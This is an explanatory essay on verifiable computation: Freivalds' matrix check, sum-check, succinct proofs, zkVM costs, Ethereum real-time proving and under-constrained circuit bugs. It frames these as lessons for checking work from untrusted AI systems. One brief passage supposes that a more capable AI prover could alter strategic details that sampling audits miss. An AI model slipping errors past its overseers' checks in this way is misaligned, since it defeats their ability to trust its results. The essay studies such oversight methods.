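# What verifiable computation in practice teaches about checking untrusted AI work

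## Checking a computation without redoing it

Verifiable computation is a field of computer science and cryptography that studies how a weak machine can check the work of a strong machine it does not trust, using less computation than repeating the work would take. The main ideas date from the 1980s and early 1990s and remained theoretical for about two decades. Commercial systems now use them, above all on public blockchains, where accepting a false result can cost someone money. This experience is relevant to the newer problem of deciding whether to accept work done by AI systems. These systems write proofs, software and research reports faster than people can read them, and some of this work is beyond what its readers could have produced.

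*Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) contains the best-known statement of this aim, which is for one reliable PC to monitor a "herd of supercomputers" running powerful but unreliable software on untested hardware. In the paper, a Solver competes on the open market to serve a user, and a Checker, a tiny device, is the only part of the arrangement anyone has to trust. The reasoning was partly economic, since it is cheaper to make one small device reliable and use it for every problem than to make each supercomputer reliable. The paper was also motivated by doubts about long mathematical proofs. The proof of the Four Color Theorem depended on a long computer run, and the classification of the finite simple groups filled some 15,000 pages that probably no single person had checked in full. Running a long computation again does not settle such doubts,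 because a systematic error in the implementation can recur.

Babai and colleagues proved that the Checker's work can grow as slowly as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. Even the number of particles in the visible universe has a logarithm under 300. But the Solver has to write up the computation in a redundant form, which takes about t^(1+ε) steps for a computation of t steps. The designer chooses ε, and a smaller ε means less work for the Solver but more for the Checker.

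### Provers and verifiers

Later authors speak of a prover and a verifier. The prover, which may be dishonest, does the work and tries to convince others that the result is right. The verifier, the weaker party, decides whether to accept it. In Walfish and Blumberg's *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* (2015), the verifier sends a program p and an input x, and the prover returns an output y. The prover then answers questions or supplies a certificate, and the verifier accepts or rejects the claim that y = p(x).

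Such a procedure needs two properties. Completeness means the verifier accepts a correct result from an honest prover. Soundness means the verifier rejects a false result except with small probability, whatever the prover does. This probability comes from the verifier's coin flips, so it does not depend on how often provers cheat or make mistakes. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, calls the chance of accepting a false result the soundness error. Even a soundness error of one half is useful, because the verifier can repeat the procedure to reduce the error.

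Statistical soundness holds against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power. Computational soundness is weaker and holds only against provers that cannot solve certain hard problems, such as breaking a particular cryptosystem. Thaler calls a system with only computational soundness an "argument". In an argument, convincing certificates for false statements exist, so security depends on nobody having the computing power to find one.

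Completeness and soundness also require different evidence. Anyone can test completeness by running honest provers. Soundness is a claim about every possible cheating strategy, including those nobody has thought of, so accepting many correct results from honest provers is no evidence for it. Walfish and Blumberg see an advantage in covering every strategy, because the designer specifies correct behavior once and, unlike the designer of a spam filter, never has to list the ways a prover could go wrong.

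### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

The standard small example is a method for checking matrix multiplication that Freivalds published in 1977. Lecture notes from the University of Washington's *CSE525* describe it as one of the first published uses of randomization in algorithms. The prover receives two n-by-n matrices A and B and returns a matrix C, claiming that it is their product. The verifier picks a random vector x of zeros and ones, computes A(Bx) and Cx, and accepts if the two agree. Multiplying B by x first saves work because the verifier then only has to multiply matrices by vectors. If C equals AB, the two results agree for every x, so the method has perfect completeness.

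Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover returns rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), with one entry wrong. There are four possible vectors:

| x | A(Bx) | Cx | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error exposed |
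| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error exposed |

Half of the vectors expose the error, and at least half do for any wrong product, whatever the size of the matrices. If C is wrong, it differs from AB by some non-zero amount d in some row i and column j. Switching the j-th coordinate of x from 0 to 1, with the others fixed, changes the gap between the two sides in row i by d, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two choices. In each pair of vectors that differ only in the j-th coordinate, at least one therefore exposes the error. A wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and k rounds, each with a fresh vector, with probability at most 1/2^k. Twenty rounds bring the chance below one in a million.

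One round takes about 3n² multiplications, n² for each of the three matrix-vector products. Multiplying the matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³. For n = 10,000, that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion, and even twenty rounds take less than a hundredth as many as the full computation. Thaler describes a variant that needs only one round. The verifier does all arithmetic modulo a large prime p, picks one random number r, and uses the vector (1, r, r², …). A false product then passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p, which is less than one in 200 trillion for n = 10,000 and a prime near 2^61.

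A verifier could also recompute a few entries of C, as an ordinary audit does. Each entry takes n multiplications, so the verifier could recompute 30,000 of the 100 million entries with the same number of multiplications as one round of Freivalds' check. If a single entry is false, the audit has a 0.03 percent chance of detecting it. Freivalds' check detects it with probability at least one half, because every entry in a row of C contributes to the sum that the verifier compares.

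The prover must not know x in advance, because a prover who expects (1, 0) can put any error in the second column undetected. Otherwise, the bound of one half does not depend on anything about the prover, including its speed, ingenuity or motives. This property is called statistical soundness, and it is the one a verifier would most like to have when the prover is more capable. Here, randomness makes the check fast. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) calls the n² running time essentially the best possible, and describes an equally fast check without randomness, for arbitrary matrices, as a goal researchers had long pursued without success.

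The comparison with n³ somewhat overstates the check's advantage, since faster ways to multiply exist. Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, in which case multiplying large matrices would take hardly more operations than checking the product. Bennett and colleagues, who wanted a deterministic check faster than multiplication, had to assume that the exponent was larger than 2. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated method with exponent 9/4, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm for it. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that on November 24 the company released a proof that no method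 can have a lower exponent. This proves the assumption that Bennett and colleagues made, so checking a product of large matrices provably takes fewer operations than computing it.

At ordinary sizes, the proven saving from checking is small. The paper's bound for a fixed size, which Maier quotes, is at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, compared with 300 million for one check, and the ratio grows only as the fourth root of n. One check modulo a large prime stays below the bound, but twenty rounds with zeros and ones exceed it. The saving in practice is much larger because the algorithms with the lowest exponents are too complicated to use.

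### From interactive proofs to working systems

Freivalds' check relies on a special feature of matrix multiplication that most programs lack. A reader cannot tell from the output of a climate simulation, for instance, whether the program ran correctly. The general theory began in 1985, when Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and separately Babai, introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover and uses randomness to catch false claims. By the early 1990s theorists had shown that very complicated statements have such proofs, though the honest prover often needed impossible amounts of computing power. Kilian then showed how a prover could commit to a long proof and reveal only the places the verifier asks about, and Micali, in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, showed that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum,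 in *Delegating Computation* (full version 2017), made the honest prover's work realistic for computations that split well into parallel parts, while still protecting the verifier against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power. The first prototype followed in 2011, when Setty, Blumberg and Walfish, in *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations*, checked matrix products with a general method whose earlier designs had required more than eleven orders of magnitude too much computation. Four years later Walfish and Blumberg still judged no system practical enough to attract venture capital. By 2023, according to Thaler, a number of real-world systems used succinct proofs (SNARKs), which are short certificates of correct execution that are quick to check and fit in one message, although producing them still took a lot of computation.

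### Four ways to get assurance

A proof is one of four ways to gain confidence in a computation that someone else ran. The most common is recomputation, in which the user either compares answers from several machines or redoes a small sample of the work. Walfish and Blumberg note that comparing answers works only if the machines fail independently, but cloud providers tend to run the same hardware and software everywhere. Sampling works only if errors are frequent enough to show up in the sample. Setty and colleagues add that a prover who understands the computation better than the auditor can alter a few strategic bits that the audit will miss. The same objection applies directly to AI systems that know more about a task than their overseers, though Setty and colleagues were writing about ordinary servers.

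In a dispute-based system, a result stands unless a second party challenges it. If one does, the two parties repeatedly halve the stretch of computation they disagree about until a referee has a single step to check. A trillion steps take about forty halvings. The method takes little extra computation as long as nobody objects, but it needs at least one honest party who has redone the work and is ready to object in time. With trusted hardware, a chip signs a statement, known as an attestation, about which program it is running. The user has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the chip. Proofs require the fewest assumptions about the prover, but the prover has to do extra computation.

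### Three questions about AI work

Babai and colleagues wrote about faulty software and hardware, and Freivalds wrote about matrices. Applying their results to AI systems is an inference, and it holds for only some of the questions a user might have. A company that orders a sorting routine from an AI coding service might ask whether the service ran the model it advertised, whether the routine sorts correctly, and whether the code is any good. A check that answers one of these questions may be useless for the others.

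The question closest to the classical theory is whether a stated program was run. An AI model is a program, made up largely of matrix multiplications, so in principle a prover can show that a particular model produced a particular output. Such a proof would show the company that the service had not substituted a cheaper model, but not that the routine works, since a correctly executed model can produce a wrong answer. Babai and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their result. Their Checker verifies only that the computation the user specified was carried out correctly, so a buggy program passes even if it doesn't compute the function the user wanted.

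Whether a result meets a formal specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct, is a separate matter. "C equals AB" is one such specification, and Freivalds' check tests it regardless of how C was produced. The lower bound for matrix multiplication is AI work that can also be checked against a formal specification. OpenAI's preprint runs to 111 pages, but the company also supplied a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a small program can check. On December 5, 2026, the website Go Check Yourself reported in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it had rebuilt the Lean proof and passed it through two separate checking programs. A reader who relies on these programs still has to read the statement they checked. Maier notes that the Lean theorem concerns algorithms without division, while the theorem in the preprint allows it.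 This difference does little harm here, but no proof checker will flag a difference of this kind. Babai and colleagues addressed the same danger in 1991 by requiring the statement of the theorem to be in an error-correcting code, because a checker that reads only a few symbols could otherwise accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem.

Whether a result is good by human judgement is the hardest of the three to fit into the theory. No equation defines readable code, a fair summary or a promising research plan. The verifier has to consult an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings it cannot inspect, and here the oracle is a person who is slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. Researchers have proposed methods for this case, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. But the approach Walfish and Blumberg describe starts from a specification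 of correct behavior, and nobody knows how to write one for much of the work people want from AI systems.

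## How a succinct proof works and what it costs

A general proof system can check programs that lack the algebraic structure Freivalds' check relies on. It turns the record of a program's run into polynomials, which a verifier can test at random points. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* describes a scheme in which the prover and verifier first translate the program into a circuit, which is a set of equations. The prover then runs the program, records every intermediate value and encodes the record. The verifier reads only the answers to a few random questions about the encoding.

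### From a program to equations

Suppose a program starts with 2 and repeats the same step four times, doubling the number and adding one. The list of values it produces, 2, 5, 11, 23 and 47, is its execution trace, and the last value is its output. In a zkVM, a proof system for a general-purpose processor, the trace is a large table. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes it as having one row for each clock cycle and one column for each register, the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on. Longer programs have more rows, so they take more computation to prove.

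The circuit consists of equations that every correct trace satisfies. Each step of the small program needs one equation, next − 2 × current − 1 = 0. Equations can also express logic. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are bits, z₃ − z₁z₂ is zero exactly when z₃ equals z₁ AND z₂, and Walfish and Blumberg give similar formulas for OR and NOT. Once the input and the claimed output are fixed, a false output leaves at least one equation unsatisfied, whatever intermediate values the prover chooses.

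If the prover sent the whole trace, reading it would take the verifier as long as running the program. Reading only a few random rows would probably miss a single false one, just as checking a few matrix entries would probably miss a single wrong entry.

### Why the encoding exposes a single wrong step

We can label the four steps of the small program with the pairs of binary digits (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The polynomial 5 + 18a + 6b + 18ab then gives the number after step (a, b). If a prover falsifies the last step and claims 48, the polynomial for the false trace is 5 + 18a + 6b + 19ab. All arithmetic is modulo 97, meaning that only the remainder after division by 97 counts, and a and b can each take 97 values instead of two.

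| Point (a, b) | Correct trace | False trace |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), step 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 1), step 2 | 11 | 11 |
| (1, 0), step 3 | 23 | 23 |
| (1, 1), step 4 | 47 | 48 |
| (2, 3) | 70 | 76 |
| (10, 20) | 25 | 31 |
| (50, 7) | 69 | 31 |

The two polynomials differ by ab, which is zero only when a or b is zero. They therefore disagree at 9,216 of the 9,409 possible points, or 98 percent, although they disagree at only one of the four steps. A trace of a billion steps needs labels of 30 binary digits, and real systems do arithmetic with numbers of 128 or 256 bits. With 128-bit numbers, the encodings of two such traces that differ in a single step agree at fewer than one point in 10³⁷.

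The verifier has no correct encoding to compare with, so it tests the equations. The prover also encodes the numbers before each step, 2, 5, 11 and 23, as 2 + 9a + 3b + 9ab. Putting both polynomials into the equation gives zero everywhere if the trace is correct. The false trace gives ab, so checking a single random point would probably expose the error.

That shortcut works only because the program never multiplies two numbers from its trace. If each step squared its number, the equation for a correct trace would hold at the four steps but fail at most other points, so a non-zero value at a random point would not show that the trace was false. The verifier therefore uses a sum over the steps alone, with the error at each step multiplied by a random weight. This sum is zero for a correct trace and almost never zero for a false one. Without the weights, an error of +1 could cancel an error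 of −1. Adding up a billion terms would again take as long as running the program, so the prover does the addition and the verifier checks it with a method called sum-check.

### Sum-check, round by round

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published the sum-check protocol in 1992. For the polynomial f(x, y, z) = xy + 2z, again modulo 97, setting each variable to 0 or 1 gives eight values that sum to 10. Suppose a dishonest prover claims the sum is 11.

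In the first round, the prover adds up the terms for every choice of y and z but leaves x open. The correct result is the line 2x + 4, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 4 and 6, which add up to 10. To support the claim of 11, the prover has to send a different line, such as 3x + 4. The verifier confirms that 4 + 7 = 11 and then picks a random value for x, say 10. The prover's line gives 34 at that value, but the true line gives 24, so the prover now has to defend a false claim about a smaller sum, the four terms that remain once x is 10. The second round does the same for y, and the third for z.

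| Round | Honest line | Line sent | Verifier's check | Random choice | Claimed value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x + 4 | 3x + 4 | 4 + 7 = 11 | x = 10 | 34 | 24 |
| 2 | 20y + 2 | 30y + 2 | 2 + 32 = 34 | y = 5 | 55 | 5 |
| 3 | 2z + 50 | 5z + 25 | 25 + 30 = 55 | z = 20 | 28 | 90 |

The prover has passed every check so far. The verifier then computes f(10, 5, 20) itself, gets 90 instead of 28, and rejects. Walfish and Blumberg compare the process to a lawyer's questioning, in which each answer limits what the witness can say next.

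The prover escapes detection only if a random choice falls where the false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, so the chance is at most 1/97 in each round and 3/97 overall, about 3 percent. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that in general the chance is at most m·d/|F| for m variables, degree d in each variable, and |F| possible values. A sum of a billion terms has 30 variables and takes 30 rounds. With degree 3 and 128-bit numbers, a false total passes with probability below one in 10³⁶. As with Freivalds' check, this bound holds however capable the prover is.

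### Commitment and the final check

The last check requires the value of the polynomial at a random point. In the example the verifier knew the formula, but in a real proof the polynomial comes from a trace the verifier has never seen. The verifier can't simply ask the prover for the value, since the prover would reply with whatever number makes the check succeed.

Before the verifier chooses any random numbers, the prover sends a commitment, a short value that fixes the whole encoded trace. At the end, the prover sends the encoding's value at the random point, with evidence that it matches the commitment. The verifier puts that value into the circuit's equations and compares the result with the last number from sum-check.

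Commitments also make the proof short. With sum-check alone, the verifier would still need the data behind the polynomial (ZKProof, 2020). However, commitments weaken the guarantee to computational soundness, because a prover able to break the commitment could change the trace after seeing the questions. Most deployed systems also use the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which a hash function replaces the verifier in choosing the random numbers, so the whole proof fits in one message.

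### What the prover pays

The prover does nearly all the work. In 2015 Walfish and Blumberg reported that provers did several orders of magnitude more work than the programs they were proving, and called the systems of the time "basically toys". The main exception was a protocol by Thaler for computations made of similar parallel blocks, where the prover did only 10 to 100 times the original work.

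Ten years later, Thaler estimated in a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs* that zkVM provers still did close to a million times the work of the program itself. He set a first target of 100,000 times and a second of 10,000, and expected someone to reach the second within two years, though that might require new ideas. Thaler is a research partner at a16z crypto, an investment firm that develops a zkVM called Jolt. According to a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*, Jolt's overhead fell below 100,000 times in 2025, when other systems were still at about a million. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* puts the 2026 version's overhead at roughly 10,000 times. These are a developer's measurements of its own product, but the code is open source, so others can repeat them.

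Overhead measures total work, which a prover can spread over many processor cores. The 2026 version of Jolt proves over 2 million processor cycles per second on a MacBook, or over 10 million with the laptop's graphics chip. An ordinary laptop processor runs about 3 billion cycles per second, so one second of computing takes up to 25 minutes to prove, or up to five with the graphics chip. Proving that second in one piece would also take 600 gigabytes of memory, at Jolt's 200 bytes per cycle. To limit memory use, most zkVMs prove a long run in pieces and then prove that the pieces have valid proofs, a technique called recursion.

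*Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) attributes most of the prover's work to committing to data and proving that the committed data is well-formed. Both tasks require arithmetic on very large numbers. In the 2025 version of Jolt, a single processor cycle, which might only add two numbers, required the prover to do just under 800 multiplications in 256-bit arithmetic. A zkVM also lacks much of what makes modern processors fast. It executes instructions strictly one after another and has to emulate floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions (*Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance*, 2025).

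How a program is written also affects how much computation it takes to prove. Ethereum, the largest blockchain for general programs, runs them on its own virtual machine. To prove these runs, a zkVM has to simulate that machine on top of its own. *vApps* (2025) found that this could take up to 832 times as many cycles as running equivalent native code in the zkVM.

### What the verifier pays

Checking a result with an early verifier often saved no time over computing it directly. In Walfish and Blumberg's test, multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices took 3.5 milliseconds, and checking the product took between 10 and 36 milliseconds in the systems they plotted. With larger matrices, checking would have taken less time relative to multiplying, as it does in Freivalds' check.

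Thaler's second target allows 16 milliseconds for checking and 256 kilobytes for the proof. He included these limits because a prover can look fast by leaving more of the work to the verifier, in the extreme case by sending the whole trace and proving nothing. "Succinct" has no agreed threshold. a16z crypto's *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)* calls any proof succinct if it grows more slowly than the data it replaces, whereas many authors require the proof to grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of the running time.

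Proof sizes vary by a factor of more than a thousand. By 2013, some systems with a trusted setup had proofs of under 300 bytes. Proofs from the zkVM Jolt were about 50 kilobytes in 2025 and are up to 100 kilobytes in the 2026 version, which a16z crypto designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the firm, proofs from other zkVMs with that protection range from over 200 kilobytes to 600 or more.

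Proof size matters most on a blockchain, where every node receives the proof and whoever submits it pays a fee. Ethereum measures computation in gas. The main operation in checking the smallest proofs is called a pairing check, and EIP-1108, a 2019 revision of Ethereum's fee schedule, set its price at 45,000 gas plus 34,000 for each pairing. A proof that needs four pairings costs 181,000 gas at those rates, before charges for data, compared with 21,000 for a simple transfer. The fee for a pairing check does not depend on how many transactions the proof covers.

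### One-time preparation

Some systems require setup work before the first proof, so the verifier saves work overall only if it checks many results. Walfish and Blumberg calculated how many matrix products a verifier would have to check before it did less work than computing them itself with a slow, exact method. The number was in the thousands for Zaatar and Pinocchio, two of the better general systems, and 980,000 for Ginger. For TinyRAM, a forerunner of today's zkVMs, it would have been 265 million, and the setup would have taken about nine months of computing.

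Newer designs have made the work of preparing each circuit much less important. Groth16, which has very small proofs, still requires a new trusted setup for each circuit, but Plonk needs only one for all circuits up to a given size, and the systems a16z crypto calls "transparent" need none. In a zkVM, the circuit describes a processor instead of a particular program, so the same preparation can serve any program the processor can run.

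### Proving Ethereum in real time

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and each validator, a machine that approves blocks, executes the transactions again. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) sets out a plan for validators to check proofs instead, perhaps three for each block, from different zkVMs. Sending data across the network takes about 1.5 seconds, so the Ethereum Foundation defined "real time" as proving at least 99 percent of blocks within 10 seconds. The hardware must cost no more than $100,000 and use no more than 10 kilowatts, so that some people can run it at home. A proof may be up to 300 kibibytes. The security target is 128 bits, meaning a forger would need about 2¹²⁸ operations, though the Foundation would accept 100 bits at first.

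In May 2025, Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube* reported that 93 percent of the blocks tested were proved within 12 seconds. Succinct estimated that doing this continuously would take about 160 RTX 4090 graphics cards, in a cluster costing $300,000 to $400,000. Later that year, its *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reported 99.7 percent within 12 seconds on 16 of the newer RTX 5090 cards, though only 95.4 percent within 10. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) describes a July 2026 test that met the 10-second limit with four cards. The test covered 7,200 blocks, about a day's worth, with an average time of 5.0 seconds and 99 percent finished within 9.7. By October, another developer, ZKsync, said a single card had been enough in its own test, according to EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026).

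Drawing ten kilowatts for ten seconds uses about 0.03 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs less than a cent at typical household prices. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, so Sun's four cards would use about 0.003 kilowatt-hours for an average block, not counting the rest of the computer.

The price of a proof has fallen even faster than the number of cards. Aligned Layer's *The year of zkVM real-time proving* gives a price of 50 cents to $2 per block for one service in April 2025. By January 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *ZKsync Airbender zkVM* (2026) reported a price of less than one cent on a single RTX 4090, but that proof took 51 seconds on average, too slow for real-time proving. Estimates of the overall improvement differ. Kadianakis's *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (2025) reported that proving time had dropped from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and costs by a factor of 45. Ethproofs (2025),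 the public leaderboard for these systems, reported that time had fallen fivefold and cost fifteenfold since its launch in January 2025.

Ethereum does not yet depend on these proofs. Sun's software was a preview release, unsuitable for production, and it offered 100-bit security, which the Foundation accepts only as a starting point. In October 2026 a researcher at the Foundation was testing 16 cards on Sepolia, a test network. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026), the cards had generated more than 36,000 proofs, in six to seven seconds each, but validators still ran the software that executes transactions.

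Results for ordinary blocks can also be misleading, because some operations take little computation to execute but a great deal to prove. *The Hunt* calls blocks with too many of these operations "prover killers", and an attacker could create one. The Foundation therefore also tests provers on worst-case blocks, according to zkSecurity.

### Who pays, and when it is worth it

Suppose running a program takes T units of computation, generating a proof that it ran correctly takes k times as much, and checking the proof takes V. If N parties each run the program, they do N·T units of work in total. If one party generates a proof and all N check it, the total is k·T + N·V. When checking takes very little computation, the proof therefore reduces total work only if more than about k parties would otherwise have run the program, which means more than about 10,000 parties when k is 10,000. At that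 overhead, a single user who could rerun the program would need about 10,000 times less computation to do so than it takes to generate and check a proof.

A blockchain can have that many checkers. In 2025 Thaler noted that proving all of Ethereum's activity would cost under $1 million a year, while each node did only about $25 worth of computing. At $1 million, the proofs would have paid for themselves once they replaced the work of 40,000 nodes. Ethereum produces about 2.6 million blocks a year, so at one cent per block, proving them all costs about $26,000. The proofs would then pay for themselves with about a thousand nodes, if each still did $25 worth of computing.

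The party that pays for a proof is usually not the one that avoids computation because of it. In a rollup, a system that executes transactions off a blockchain and posts the results there, the operator pays for the prover and the fee to check the proof, then recovers the money from users. The blockchain's nodes avoid executing the transactions. This works because the nodes' capacity is scarce, unlike the operator's.

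Sometimes the verifier cannot run the program at all, because it is a phone or a program on a blockchain, or because the data is private or too large to download. The comparison with rerunning is then irrelevant, and what matters is whether the assurance justifies the computation the prover must do. Walfish and Blumberg gave the example of a spacecraft, whose owners would care far more about correctness than about computing costs.

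Applying this arithmetic to AI services is an inference. A company that wants one answer, and has the model and the computers to run it, would save money by recomputing the answer rather than using a proof. A general-purpose proof makes more sense when thousands of people rely on the result, or when the provider keeps the model secret and nobody else can run it.

### How far the cost can fall

Developers of specialised systems and hardware would object that today's overhead is a poor guide to the future. The number of graphics cards needed for real-time proving fell from about 160 in May 2025 to one in October 2026. Newer cards account for part of this drop, but Succinct's 16-card result and ZKsync's one-card result came less than a year and a half apart, and Sun's team halved the hardware it needed within weeks. Systems built for one kind of computation can reduce overhead further, and Thaler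 showed this more than a decade ago with a 10-to-100-fold overhead for regular computations. AI models are an obvious candidate for such a system because they rely on repeated matrix multiplications, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one designed for them.

Thaler accepts that hardware and specialisation matter, but warns against treating them as progress in proof systems. Ethereum blocks consist largely of hashing and signature checks, for which developers write special circuits called precompiles. Adding precompiles and graphics cards can easily make a system 50 times faster without improving how it proves anything else. The figure of roughly 10,000 for Jolt is therefore the better guide for an arbitrary program. However far that figure falls, the prover still has to run the program before proving it, so having one trusted party rerun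 the program will always take less computation than producing a proof.

Precompiles also risk introducing bugs that speed measurements do not reveal. Developers write most precompiles by hand, equation by equation, and Thaler considers those without a formal proof of correctness "almost certainly riddled with bugs". He advises treating a zkVM's speed as provisional until its protocol and verifier have been formally verified, because fixing some of the bugs will make it slower.

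## Errors in the statement that is proved

A succinct proof shows that some trace satisfies every equation in the circuit. If a developer leaves out an equation, executions that the program forbids may satisfy the remaining equations, and a prover can then produce a valid proof of a false result. Engineers call such a circuit under-constrained. The tiny error probability of sum-check does not protect against this, and neither does repeating the check, because the false trace satisfies the equations that the verifier tests.

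### Dividing 7 by 2

The equations in a circuit can add and multiply, but they can't directly divide whole numbers. To prove that it divided a by b correctly, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that a = b·q + r. For 7 divided by 2, the correct answer is 3 remainder 1. The equation also holds for 2 remainder 3, 1 remainder 5 and 0 remainder 7, because the check does not require the remainder to be smaller than the divisor.

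Arithmetic modulo a prime adds many more false answers. Modulo 97, as in the earlier examples, every quotient from 0 to 96 has a remainder that makes the equation hold. The circuit therefore accepts 97 answers, and 96 of them are false. Here are a few:

| Quotient q | Remainder r | 2q + r | Modulo 97 | Condition that excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | none (correct answer) |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | r < 2 |
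| 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 | r < 2 |
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | r < 2 |
| 4 | 96 | 104 | 7 | r < 2 |
| 52 | 0 | 104 | 7 | a limit on q |

Requiring r < 2 still leaves one false answer, 52 remainder 0. The circuit also has to limit the quotient, for example to 7 or less, so that 2q + r stays below 97. *Ensuring Correct Integer Division in Circom* (2025), a tutorial for a widely used circuit language, suggests either adding a constraint on the quotient or doing the division bit by bit.

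Even "r < b" is awkward to express, because numbers modulo a prime have no natural order. Modulo 97, for example, 96 is also −1. One way is to require that b − r − 1 fit into a few binary digits, say four. With b = 2, r = 3 gives −2, which is 95 modulo 97 and needs seven digits, so the circuit rejects it. But r = 96 gives 2, which fits, so the circuit wrongly accepts it. The comparison works only if the circuit separately checks that r is small.

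Professional developers have made several versions of this mistake. Zellic's *Unconstrained arithmetic operations*, from an audit of the Brevis developer kit, reports unsound division for four integer types. zkSecurity's *Audit of Lighter's Block and Delta Layers* found a circuit that let the remainder equal the divisor, so 6 divided by 2 could give 2 remainder 2. Zokyo's *PSE & Scroll zkEVM* describes a missing constraint in a circuit for computing remainders. In March 2026 the privacy project Aztec merged a correction by dbanks12 (2026), *fix!: AVM was missing range check on remainder for div in ALU*. The circuit had compared the remainder with the divisor but had not checked that the remainder was small enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

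### From code to equations

In ordinary code, the line that computes a value also determines it. In a circuit language, the developer often has to write one piece of code that computes the values in the trace and another that states the equations they must satisfy. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security faults in succinct proofs, describes confusion between the two as a frequent problem. If a developer writes the computation but forgets the equation, an honest prover still gets the right value, but a dishonest one can substitute any number.

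Simple conditions can require unfamiliar tricks. Chaliasos and colleagues explain that a prover can show a number X is not zero by supplying a second number H such that X·H = 1. For example, if the arithmetic is modulo 97 and X is 2, then H is 49, because 2·49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. No H works when X is zero, so this single equation is enough. A developer used to writing "if x is not zero" has to learn many such substitutes and recognise when each one is incomplete.

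A zkVM spares application programmers this work, but its developers have to do it for an entire processor. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026) note in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* that arithmetic modulo a prime does not behave like 32-bit hardware. So developers have to rebuild overflow, negative numbers and operations on individual bits out of additions and multiplications, usually by splitting numbers into bytes and checking each byte's range. A production zkVM has hundreds of thousands of equations, and any of these reconstructions can differ from the processor's rules.

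Rare cases need their own equations, because equations that are correct for ordinary inputs can fail on them. Ordinary division of a by b can be checked with the equation a = b·q + r and the condition r < b, where q is the quotient and r is the remainder. In RISC-V, the open processor design that most zkVMs imitate, division by zero gives a quotient of −1 and a remainder equal to the dividend. But when b = 0, the equation holds for every quotient as long as r = a, and the condition r < b rejects the answer that RISC-V requires.

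Developers also have a reason to leave equations out, since each one adds to the prover's work. Chaliasos and colleagues found that some developers had simplified the logic to use fewer equations and missed unusual cases. Others had left a check to the calling program without documenting that it was required.

### Why ordinary tests miss the fault

Most bugs in ordinary software eventually cause a wrong answer or a crash. A missing equation causes neither when the prover is honest, because the program computes the right result and the correct trace satisfies all the remaining equations. To expose the fault, a tester has to construct a false trace and see whether the circuit accepts it.

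Wen and colleagues built a tool called BEAK to do this systematically. They drew up 60 rules that a correct circuit must enforce, based on the processor's specification and the way proof systems encode numbers. BEAK generates programs in which a particular rule matters, then alters the trace at the relevant step. The team tested it on 37 known faults in six leading zkVMs. Nine of these made the machine crash or give a wrong result, and the other 28 were missing constraints. BEAK found 25 of the 37, compared with five for the best earlier tool. Without the rules to guide it, BEAK still found all nine crashes and wrong results but none of the missing constraints.

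BEAK also found 14 previously unreported faults, all of which the developers have since patched. Since it missed 12 of the 37 known faults, the same systems probably contain more undiscovered faults.

### The study of 141 faults

Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 faults published between 2018 and 2024. They read 107 audit reports, 75 of which contained faults specific to succinct proofs, and added 16 public disclosures and entries from the bug trackers of popular projects. They sorted the faults by the layer of the system in which they occurred:

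| Layer | What it does | Faults | Broke soundness | From audit reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | States the equations | 99 | 94 | 86 |
| Backend | Generates and checks proofs | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Integration | Connects proofs to an application | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Frontend | Compiles circuit code | 6 | 2 | 0 |
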